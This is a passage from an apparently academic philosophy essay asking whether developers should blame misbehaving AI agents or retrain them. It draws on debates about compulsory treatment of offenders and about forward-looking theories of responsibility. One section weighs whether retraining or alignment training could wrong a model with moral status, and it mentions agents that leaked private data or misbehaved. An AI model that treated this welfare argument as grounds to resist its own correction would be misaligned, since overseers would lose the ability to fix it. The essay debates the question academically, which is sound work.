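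In *Persons and Punishment*, Herbert Morris (1968) defends punishment by comparing a society that punishes wrongdoers with one that gives them therapy. According to *The Right to Punishment*, a set of Pomona College class notes, Morris argues that people have a right to be treated as persons, which involves respecting their choices. A system of punishment respects the offender's choice by holding him responsible for it, whereas a system of therapy does not, so Morris concludes that people have a right to be punished.

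Morris supports the claim about punishment with an argument from fairness. Everyone benefits when others control themselves, and everyone has to bear the burden of self-control in return. The motorist enjoyed the safety that other drivers' self-control gave him but failed to control himself. Punishment takes away that unfair advantage and puts him back on equal terms with everyone else. In the society that relies on therapy, his attack is a symptom, something that happened in him like a fever, and the authorities have no reason in principle to wait for a symptom before starting treatment.

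A defender of the injection can answer that treatment could also follow from a choice. If the law announced that anyone convicted of a violent assault would receive the injection, the motorist could avoid it by not assaulting anyone, just as he can avoid prison. Treating him would then respect the choice he made in the car park. Whether it would respect his later choices is less clear, because he might no longer be able to consider violence and decide against it. That would depend largely on how the drug worked. A drug that gave him time to think before he hit someone would leave the decision to him, and might even make his conduct more his own, but one that made him incapable of anger would not.

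### Douglas's comparison with prison

Douglas starts from the fact that the state already locks offenders up without their consent, which would be a grave wrong if they had committed no crime. To set aside the brutality of actual prisons, he imagines "minimal incarceration", which severely restricts where an offender can go and whom he can see but leaves him as safe and healthy as anyone outside. He assumes that some offenders make themselves liable to this, and asks why they should not also be liable to being injected with a drug that would help to reform them.

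Douglas argues that people have rights to move freely and to meet whom they like for much the same reasons that they have a right to bodily integrity. If a crime weakens the first two rights enough to permit prison, someone who opposes compulsory treatment because an injection, unlike imprisonment, interferes with the body has to explain why the crime does not also weaken the right to bodily integrity.

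Douglas uses a pair of cases to test one explanation, that it takes a more serious crime to weaken the right against an injection. Jill has a new strain of Ebola, and only three months in quarantine will stop her from infecting others. Jane has the same virus, but an injection will stop her from passing it on, though it won't cure her. Both refuse. If the right against injections were clearly stronger than the right against confinement, it should take a greater danger to the public to justify injecting Jane than to justify confining Jill. Douglas doesn't find this clear, and his intuition is that quarantine needs at least as much justification as the injection.

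He then considers whether an injection does more harm or shows less respect than prison. Even a humane prison ends careers and damages relationships, while many drugs have only minor side effects. Injecting a man because one sees him as a dangerous animal would be deeply disrespectful, but so would caging him for that reason. Prison can also affect the mind directly, as when prisoners in solitary confinement begin to hallucinate.

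In *Can Medical Interventions Serve as 'Criminal Rehabilitation'?*, Barn (2016) notes that Douglas's argument appears to depend on two claims, that imprisonment without consent is justified and that forced treatment is not meaningfully different from it. Anyone who rejects the first claim can accept everything else Douglas says and conclude that the state should do neither. In *Objections to Coercive Neurocorrectives for Criminal Offenders*, Kirchmair (2019) holds that offenders' human rights should come first.

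Douglas thinks the most promising reply challenges the second claim. Jane's injection would act on a virus, whereas the motorist's is intended to alter his mind, and people may have a strong right to mental integrity even if their right to bodily integrity is no stronger than their right to move about. He leaves this open, partly because philosophers have done little work on such a right and because people constantly influence each other's minds without doing anything wrong.

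Blame is itself one of those influences. A friend who shows resentment at a broken promise is trying to change how the offender thinks without asking permission. Resentment seems to differ from the injection in that the offender can consider it, decide that it is unfair and carry on as before. So I don't expect most people to regard the injection as just a more efficient form of blame, and the right to mental integrity, if it exists, probably protects something like this opportunity to consider an influence and reject it.

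Douglas argues only that the lack of consent may not be enough to rule out injecting people by force. He does not conclude that states should do it, and he allows that there may be other reasons to offer the treatment as an alternative to prison.

### Retraining a system that has no moral status

None of these arguments depends on blame correcting the motorist better than treatment would. Lewis and Morris object to what compulsory treatment does to his standing as a person, and Douglas asks whether that objection is any stronger than the objection to prison. People's reluctance to treat offenders by force is therefore poor evidence that blame works better than modification.

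It also gives little support to the objection that the modifiability argument would recommend rewiring human beings. A defender of the argument who agrees with Lewis can say that people's rights forbid this, while one persuaded by Douglas can say that it might sometimes be permissible. Both can still advise a developer to retrain a system without moral status, meaning a system whose treatment does not matter for its own sake. Lewis objects that compulsory treatment turns a person into an object, which does not seem to apply to the salon's booking assistant because, as far as anyone can tell, it is already an object.

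The assistant also has no claim to the respect that Morris thinks punishment shows offenders. Someone could still want to reproach it to protest or to show other people her position, but neither purpose depends on whether the assistant can be repaired.

### If retraining could wrong the system

The comparison changes if an AI system has moral status. In *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?*, Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims (2025) ask whether measures that protect people from AI systems might mistreat the systems. Confining human beings, watching them constantly or altering their values would raise serious moral questions, and developers do similar things to AI systems, including alignment training, which adjusts a model's values to suit its developer's aims. MINT's *AI Welfare*, a review of recent work, calls identifying this tension the sharpest conceptual contribution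 of the recent literature. Long, Sebo and Sims consider the tension moderately strong and recommend looking for measures that serve both safety and welfare.

*AI Welfare Risks* similarly argues that reinforcement learning and restrictions on behaviour could both harm AI systems that may soon exist, if those systems have welfare. A developer who worried about retraining a model might prefer to limit the commands it can run, as Replit did. But that choice is close to the one between injecting an offender with a drug and locking him up, so Douglas's question applies here too. A restriction that leaves the model's values alone is not necessarily milder than retraining.

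One important difference between retraining a model and treating the motorist is that his character existed before the state intervened, whereas the model's values, if it has any, came from its developer's training. This may make retraining seem less intrusive, though parents also do much to form a child's values, and that does not entitle them to alter the adult's brain when they dislike the result.

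Asking the model for permission wouldn't help much either, because the developer could have trained it to agree. Its consent would then be even less reliable than that of a prisoner who accepts a drug to get parole.

The calculation should include any wrong done to the assistant as well as the engineers' time. With a single booking assistant and a cure worth 200 units, modification had an expected value of 60 and blame 30. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the assistant has moral status, blame becomes the better option only if retraining would do it a wrong of more than 3,000 units, or 15 times the value of the cure. Few people would think it that wrong to make a booking program more careful, but forcibly changing the central values of something with a humanlike mental life could easily be that bad.

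Nobody knows whether the copies of a system count as separate beings or as one. If they are separate, a patch may wrong a million of them, even though a million salons share its price. With a cure worth 100 units to each salon, the patch was worth about 80 units per copy and a reproach 10. If the chance that patching wrongs a copy is again 1 in 100, the patch becomes worse than a reproach when the wrong to each copy exceeds 7,000 units, however many copies there are. If all the copies count as one being, the wrong occurs only once and is divided across all of them, as the engineers' wages are.

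These figures assume that reproaching the assistant does it no harm, which is doubtful if it has moral status. Altehenger and Menges could set aside the usual objection to blaming the blameless because blame seemed unable to hurt a self-driving car. But a system that retraining could harm might also suffer from an angry message, and might not deserve one. A developer who took that possibility seriously would have reason to try explaining the fault plainly before scolding the system or changing its weights.

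## Whether modifiability or overextension is the stronger objection

Retraining an AI system that has no moral status seems to wrong nobody. Such a system may still respond to a scolding, however, as a dog does. If good effects are enough to justify blame, an owner seems to have the same kind of reason to blame a dog for eating the sausages as to blame a guest for stealing them. Critics who raise the overextension objection take this as a sign that forward-looking blame has the wrong targets. A reply that defeats their objection may leave the modifiability argument unanswered.

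### From the lazy schoolboy to the dog

On Smart's account, holding a lazy schoolboy responsible means, roughly, supposing that he would have done his homework if someone had given him a motive. Likewise, a dog that took some sausages might have left them alone if it had expected a smack. People reward and punish dogs without holding them responsible, and Smart's account makes it hard to distinguish the two practices. Jefferson (2019), in *Instrumentalism about Moral Responsibility Revisited*, takes this problem seriously while defending a forward-looking theory.

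The best-known critics of such theories had a different complaint, that the theories neglect the feelings blame expresses. P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment* argued that blame expresses feelings such as resentment, which respond to the good or ill will people show each other. Strawson wrote that success in regulating behaviour was "not even the right sort of basis" for condemning and punishing people (quoted in Jefferson). R. Jay Wallace (1994) objected that an approach like Smart's "leaves out the underlying attitudinal aspect of moral blame" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Bennett made the related point that moral pressure can be perfectly cheerful. McGeer (2014) counts Wallace and Bennett among the many readers who think Strawson did not justify blame by its consequences, though she reads him differently.

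These complaints are about what blame is, but they help explain why dogs would count as open to blame. Without resentment and the judgement of ill will behind it, blame is only pressure, which also works on dogs.

Wallace also noticed that a forward-looking theorist has to consider "anyone else who is susceptible to being influenced by our responses". For example, blaming an innocent schoolboy might frighten his classmates into doing their homework. The theory may therefore justify blaming innocent people, as well as species that shouldn't be blamed.

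A thermostat is a more extreme example. Nobody would say it has a motive in the ordinary sense, but some philosophers set a low bar for having goals. In *Instrumental Robots*, Köhler (2020) requires only that an agent have something like beliefs and goals that it acts on, as the self-driving car did. He notes that systems can easily meet this standard, and argues that AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, does. A thermostat arguably does too, because it registers that the room is at 16 degrees, has a target of 20 and switches on the boiler. Köhler would not hold it responsible, since he distinguishes "minimal agents", such as animals and children, from agents capable of responsibility. A theorist who cared only about changing conduct would find it harder to explain why nobody should blame a thermostat.

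But people change a thermostat by turning its dial, which isn't blame. The overextension objection is more serious for things that blame itself can change, which include dogs but not ordinary thermostats.

| Target | Can a reproach change what it does? | Can it grasp why the act was wrong? | Can anyone modify it directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with a dial | No | No | Yes |
| Dog | Yes | No | No |
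| Child of seven | Yes | Partly | No |
| AI agent that can discuss its conduct | Yes, at least within a conversation | Disputed | Yes, with access |

The dog is a problem for Smart because a reproach can change its behavior even though it cannot understand why the act was wrong. The modifiability argument depends on whether anyone can modify the target directly, which has little to do with what the target understands.

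### What each objection grants and threatens

A critic who raises the overextension objection with the example of a dog grants that scolding works, but argues that the owner isn't holding the dog responsible. A developer who relies on the modifiability objection can grant much more, including that her coding agent is a fit target for blame, that it understands the reproach, and that the reproach would do some good. She only has to argue that retraining leaves too little for the reproach to correct.

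The overextension objection is a counterexample, so one case is enough. If dogs are plainly not responsible and a theory implies that they are, the theory needs changing, however well scolding works and however much effort it takes. The modifiability argument compares blame with direct modification, so its strength depends on the fault, as it did with Replit's agent. Even where the argument succeeds, the forward-looking theory may still be true, because the developer has applied it and found that blame isn't worth the effort.

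Overextension threatens the theory wherever anyone applies it, including to people. If Smart can't distinguish the schoolboy from the dog, then a schoolmaster who claims to be holding the boy responsible may only be training him. The modifiability argument doesn't affect the schoolboy, because nobody can modify him directly, and it would apply to adults only if something like the perfect injection existed. It threatens blaming AI systems, and only when the person doing the blaming has access to modify them.

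### Requiring moral understanding

Jefferson answers the overextension objection by adopting Vargas and McGeer's view that blame aims to develop moral agency, or sensitivity to moral reasons. She counts an agent as responsible only if holding it responsible can develop or sustain its moral agency. A dog can learn to leave sausages alone, but nobody expects it to understand why, so it doesn't qualify. If some psychopaths cannot grasp moral demands, they don't qualify either, and people may have to manage them with warnings of the form "if you do x, we will do y".

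Jefferson thinks children become responsible gradually. When a one-year-old hits someone, she takes the child's hand away and says no, but she doesn't consider this blame. An older girl who kicks a playmate gets an explanation, a telling-off and probably no computer games that evening, and Jefferson considers her partly responsible. She also argues that responsibility can't be proportional to how easily others influence someone, because children would then be more responsible than adults. By that measure, a chatbot that gave way whenever a user objected would be more responsible than either.

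*Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (Gogoshin, 2021) gives a reason to doubt that people apply any such test. Nobody can observe another person's reasons for acting, so praise and blame mostly follow behaviour. Someone who helps a neighbour to impress onlookers usually gets the same thanks as someone who helps out of kindness. Gogoshin concluded that a robot that reliably followed the moral rules of its social role, if engineers could build one, would be responsible enough to join the moral community. A stricter standard would probably exclude many of its current members. Because she accepted such robots, she was not raising overextension as an objection. Her later paper starts by assuming that AI systems cannot be morally responsible.

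A well-trained guide dog might also meet her 2021 standard, which seems too generous. Jefferson could reply that a test can be hard to apply and still be the right one. People do learn something about each other's reasons by talking and by watching how they act in new situations. For example, a girl who understands why she shouldn't kick her playmate will probably see why she shouldn't bite him, but a dog that leaves sausages alone may still take ham.

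Suppose a housing association's AI agent tells one tenant about another's illness. The tenant who is ill complains and explains why this was wrong. From then on, the agent also keeps quiet about people's debts and divorces, which she never mentioned. The agent arguably passes Jefferson's test, at least if passing doesn't require consciousness. If it does pass, overextension gives no reason to exclude it from blame. But its developer can still retrain every copy overnight, and the agent's response to the tenant's explanation doesn't show that explaining works better than retraining, let alone that blaming does.

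Jefferson thinks that practices of praise and blame are justified if they make people more moral "than alternative practices would", and that people should abandon them where possible if they don't work. Like Dennett, she defends the general practice rather than every reproach. This is a good answer to someone who complains that blaming one stubborn thief won't reform him, but it doesn't answer the modifiability argument, because retraining can be a general practice too. A company can adopt a policy of retraining its agents after every serious fault, and by Jefferson's own standard the fair comparison is between that policy and a policy of blaming them.

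Jefferson's view of the dead supports the same conclusion. On her account, they are strictly speaking no longer blameworthy because they can no longer be influenced, although they were proper targets of blame while they lived and people can still say that they acted badly. A thoroughly retrained model is in a similar position. If the old version no longer runs anywhere and the new one would not repeat the fault, blame has nothing left to influence. Users can still say that the old version behaved badly, and saying so may do some good among people, but on Jefferson's theory they would be wrong to mean that it still deserved blame.

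### Protest at almost anything

If developers patched the system silently, nobody would be telling the woman on the crossing that she deserved better, so a theorist who values blame as protest and signalling can answer the modifiability argument. But protest and signalling require very little of their target. Altehenger and Menges allow protest against people who will never hear of it. If a target need not listen, learn or understand, then lacking those abilities does little to rule out blaming it.

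A landlord might set his tenants' thermostat so that the heating never warms a room above 14 degrees. The thermostat then puts his fuel bill before their comfort in much the sense in which the self-driving car put speed before pedestrians, and it arguably has goals in the minimal sense that Altehenger and Menges require. A tenant who curses it in front of her neighbours stands up for herself and shows them whose side she is on, so by Altehenger and Menges's reasoning she seems to have some reason to blame it. They could reply that this reason is weak and that she would do much better to blame the landlord. That is surely right, but a developer who retrains a model instead of scolding it is making the same kind of point, that blame might do some good but retraining would do more.

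Altehenger and Menges may accept part of this result. They apply their account of relationships to pets, and count it as a form of blame when an owner no longer wants to play with a pet that has harmed him. They also separate whether blame makes sense from whether its target is blameworthy, so they can suggest that blaming a child is sometimes permissible for its good consequences, though not fully fitting or deserved.

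This distinction makes the overextension objection much weaker. An owner who says "bad dog" can have a good reason to say it without believing that the dog is responsible. Wallace would probably answer that a response that doesn't have to fit its target isn't moral blame, and that Altehenger and Menges have justified something milder that they also call blame.

A theorist could combine the two replies by protesting only against agents that can grasp moral reasons. This view excludes the dog and the thermostat, and it still gives blame a purpose that a patch can't serve. But good effects alone don't seem to justify the restriction, because the tenant's neighbours learn as much about her from her cursing a thermostat as they would from her cursing a thinking machine. The theorist would have to justify it by fairness or fit, and then the theory would no longer be purely forward-looking.

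Jefferson sees a related danger in justifying blame by its effects on other people, because someone who isn't responsible could be used as a tool for others' moral improvement. She argues that in practice such blame does not improve other people's moral agency. Using an AI system without moral status as a tool doesn't wrong it, so the moral worry mostly disappears in that case, but her practical claim may still hold. If neighbours learn nothing about right and wrong from watching someone curse a machine, cursing it lacks one of its supposed benefits.

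Smart might have accepted that a dog can be blamed. According to Jefferson, he wanted to give up any belief or emotion that he thought depended on libertarian free will, and someone that unsentimental could say that people may blame whatever blame improves. The overextension objection would then have no force, because no number of targets would be too many. But accepting more targets would not answer the modifiability objection. If anything, that objection would apply to more cases, because many of the new targets are machines that people can easily adjust.

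### Whether modifiability explains why nobody blames a thermostat

The two objections seem to conflict. Critics who raise overextension say the theory implies that people should blame thermostats, while critics who raise modifiability say it implies that people should turn the dial instead, once they consider the alternatives. A forward-looking theorist might therefore welcome the modifiability argument as a defence against overextension. He could say that people have no reason to blame a thermostat because adjusting it works better.

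To test this defence, imagine a hotel thermostat with a microphone that turns up the heating whenever someone complains angrily about the cold. The owner can adjust the heating more precisely with an app on his phone, so he doesn't need to blame the thermostat. A guest without the app can only complain. If the app were the only reason the owner shouldn't blame the thermostat, the guest would have good reason to blame it. She does have good reason to say the angry words, but they are just a voice command, and resenting the thermostat would be as silly for her as for the owner.

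The defence fails more obviously with a dog. Its owner can train it but can't directly change its liking for sausages, so the modifiability argument doesn't rule out blaming it. The housing association's agent can follow an explanation about privacy, but its developer can retrain it, so the argument does rule out blaming it. A theory based on modifiability alone would therefore allow blame for an animal that can't understand it but not for an agent that perhaps can.

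That seems backwards. People excuse the dog because of what it can't understand, and they turn to whoever was in charge of it. Delon (2024) notes in *Letting Animals Off the Hook* that parents can be blameworthy for what happens to their children and their dogs. Similarly, Köhler thinks that when an AI system acting under human supervision causes harm, people should look for responsibility where they would if someone had used an animal as an instrument. Comparisons between dogs and robots are controversial, and Balogh (2019), in *Probing Networked Agency*, disputes one that the philosopher John Sullins drew in discussing whether robots can be moral agents. But the test here relies only on the uncontroversial fact that owners can train dogs and cannot reprogram them.

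Suppose next that the company behind the housing agent goes bankrupt, and the agent keeps running on a server that nobody can alter or switch off. The tenants can only talk to it. The loss of access does seem to matter here, because telling the agent that it wronged someone is now the best available way to correct it. If the agent can really understand the reason, calling this blame is not absurd in the way it was with the thermostat.

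Modifiability can therefore explain why a developer need not blame an agent that is otherwise fit for blame, but not why some things are unfit for blame. A forward-looking theorist still needs Jefferson's requirement, or something like it, to exclude dogs and thermostats.

### Which objection does more damage

Overextension is the stronger objection to the theory, at least in Schlick's and Smart's versions. A theory of responsibility fails at its main task if it doesn't distinguish a schoolboy from a dog, and no fact about how much effort scolding takes would fix that. Jefferson's version mostly avoids the objection, provided that people can detect moral understanding well enough to use it as a test.

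The modifiability argument also raises a problem for Schlick, who decides who is responsible by asking whom to reward or punish. If punishing the developer works better than punishing the agent, his view seems to imply that the developer is responsible and the agent isn't. If the developer then goes bankrupt, the agent becomes the best target for punishment, and so becomes responsible without having changed. But whether an agent was responsible for a past action shouldn't depend on who can modify its weights now.

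Jefferson avoids that result because she asks whether holding an agent responsible could develop its moral agency, and the answer doesn't depend on whether something else would do so better. She faces a smaller difficulty because she wants responsible agents to be suitable targets of blame in general. If a developer always did better to retrain a capable agent than to blame it, the agent would be responsible, but the developer would never have reason to blame it. Vargas can accept this more easily because he gives separate accounts of what makes an agent responsible and what justifies blame.

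For a developer who has a fault to correct, the modifiability argument matters far more than the overextension objection. If the overextension objection persuades her, she could stop describing her angry messages to an agent as blame and still keep sending them. Similarly, a dog owner who learns that scolding isn't really blame will keep scolding if it stops the dog from stealing food, and will call it training. The modifiability argument, where its premises hold, gives the developer a reason to stop sending the messages.

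The modifiability argument gives people without access, such as Shambaugh, no reason to withhold blame. The overextension objection still applies to them, because the agent in his case may have been less like a wrongdoer than like a dangerous dog whose owner should have kept it on a lead. Anyone who blames an AI as a protest can set the modifiability argument aside, with or without access, but still has to explain why a machine is a fit target.

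Which objection is stronger also depends on whether AI systems can respond to moral reasons. If no present system can, Jefferson's test already rules them all out as targets of blame, without any argument about retraining. That argument would only help a developer decide whether blaming a system was worth her time. If some systems can respond to moral reasons, or soon will, overextension gives no reason against blaming them, and modifiability becomes the main forward-looking objection. Progress in moral understanding would therefore weaken the overextension objection but not the modifiability objection, unless the same systems also became harder to retrain.
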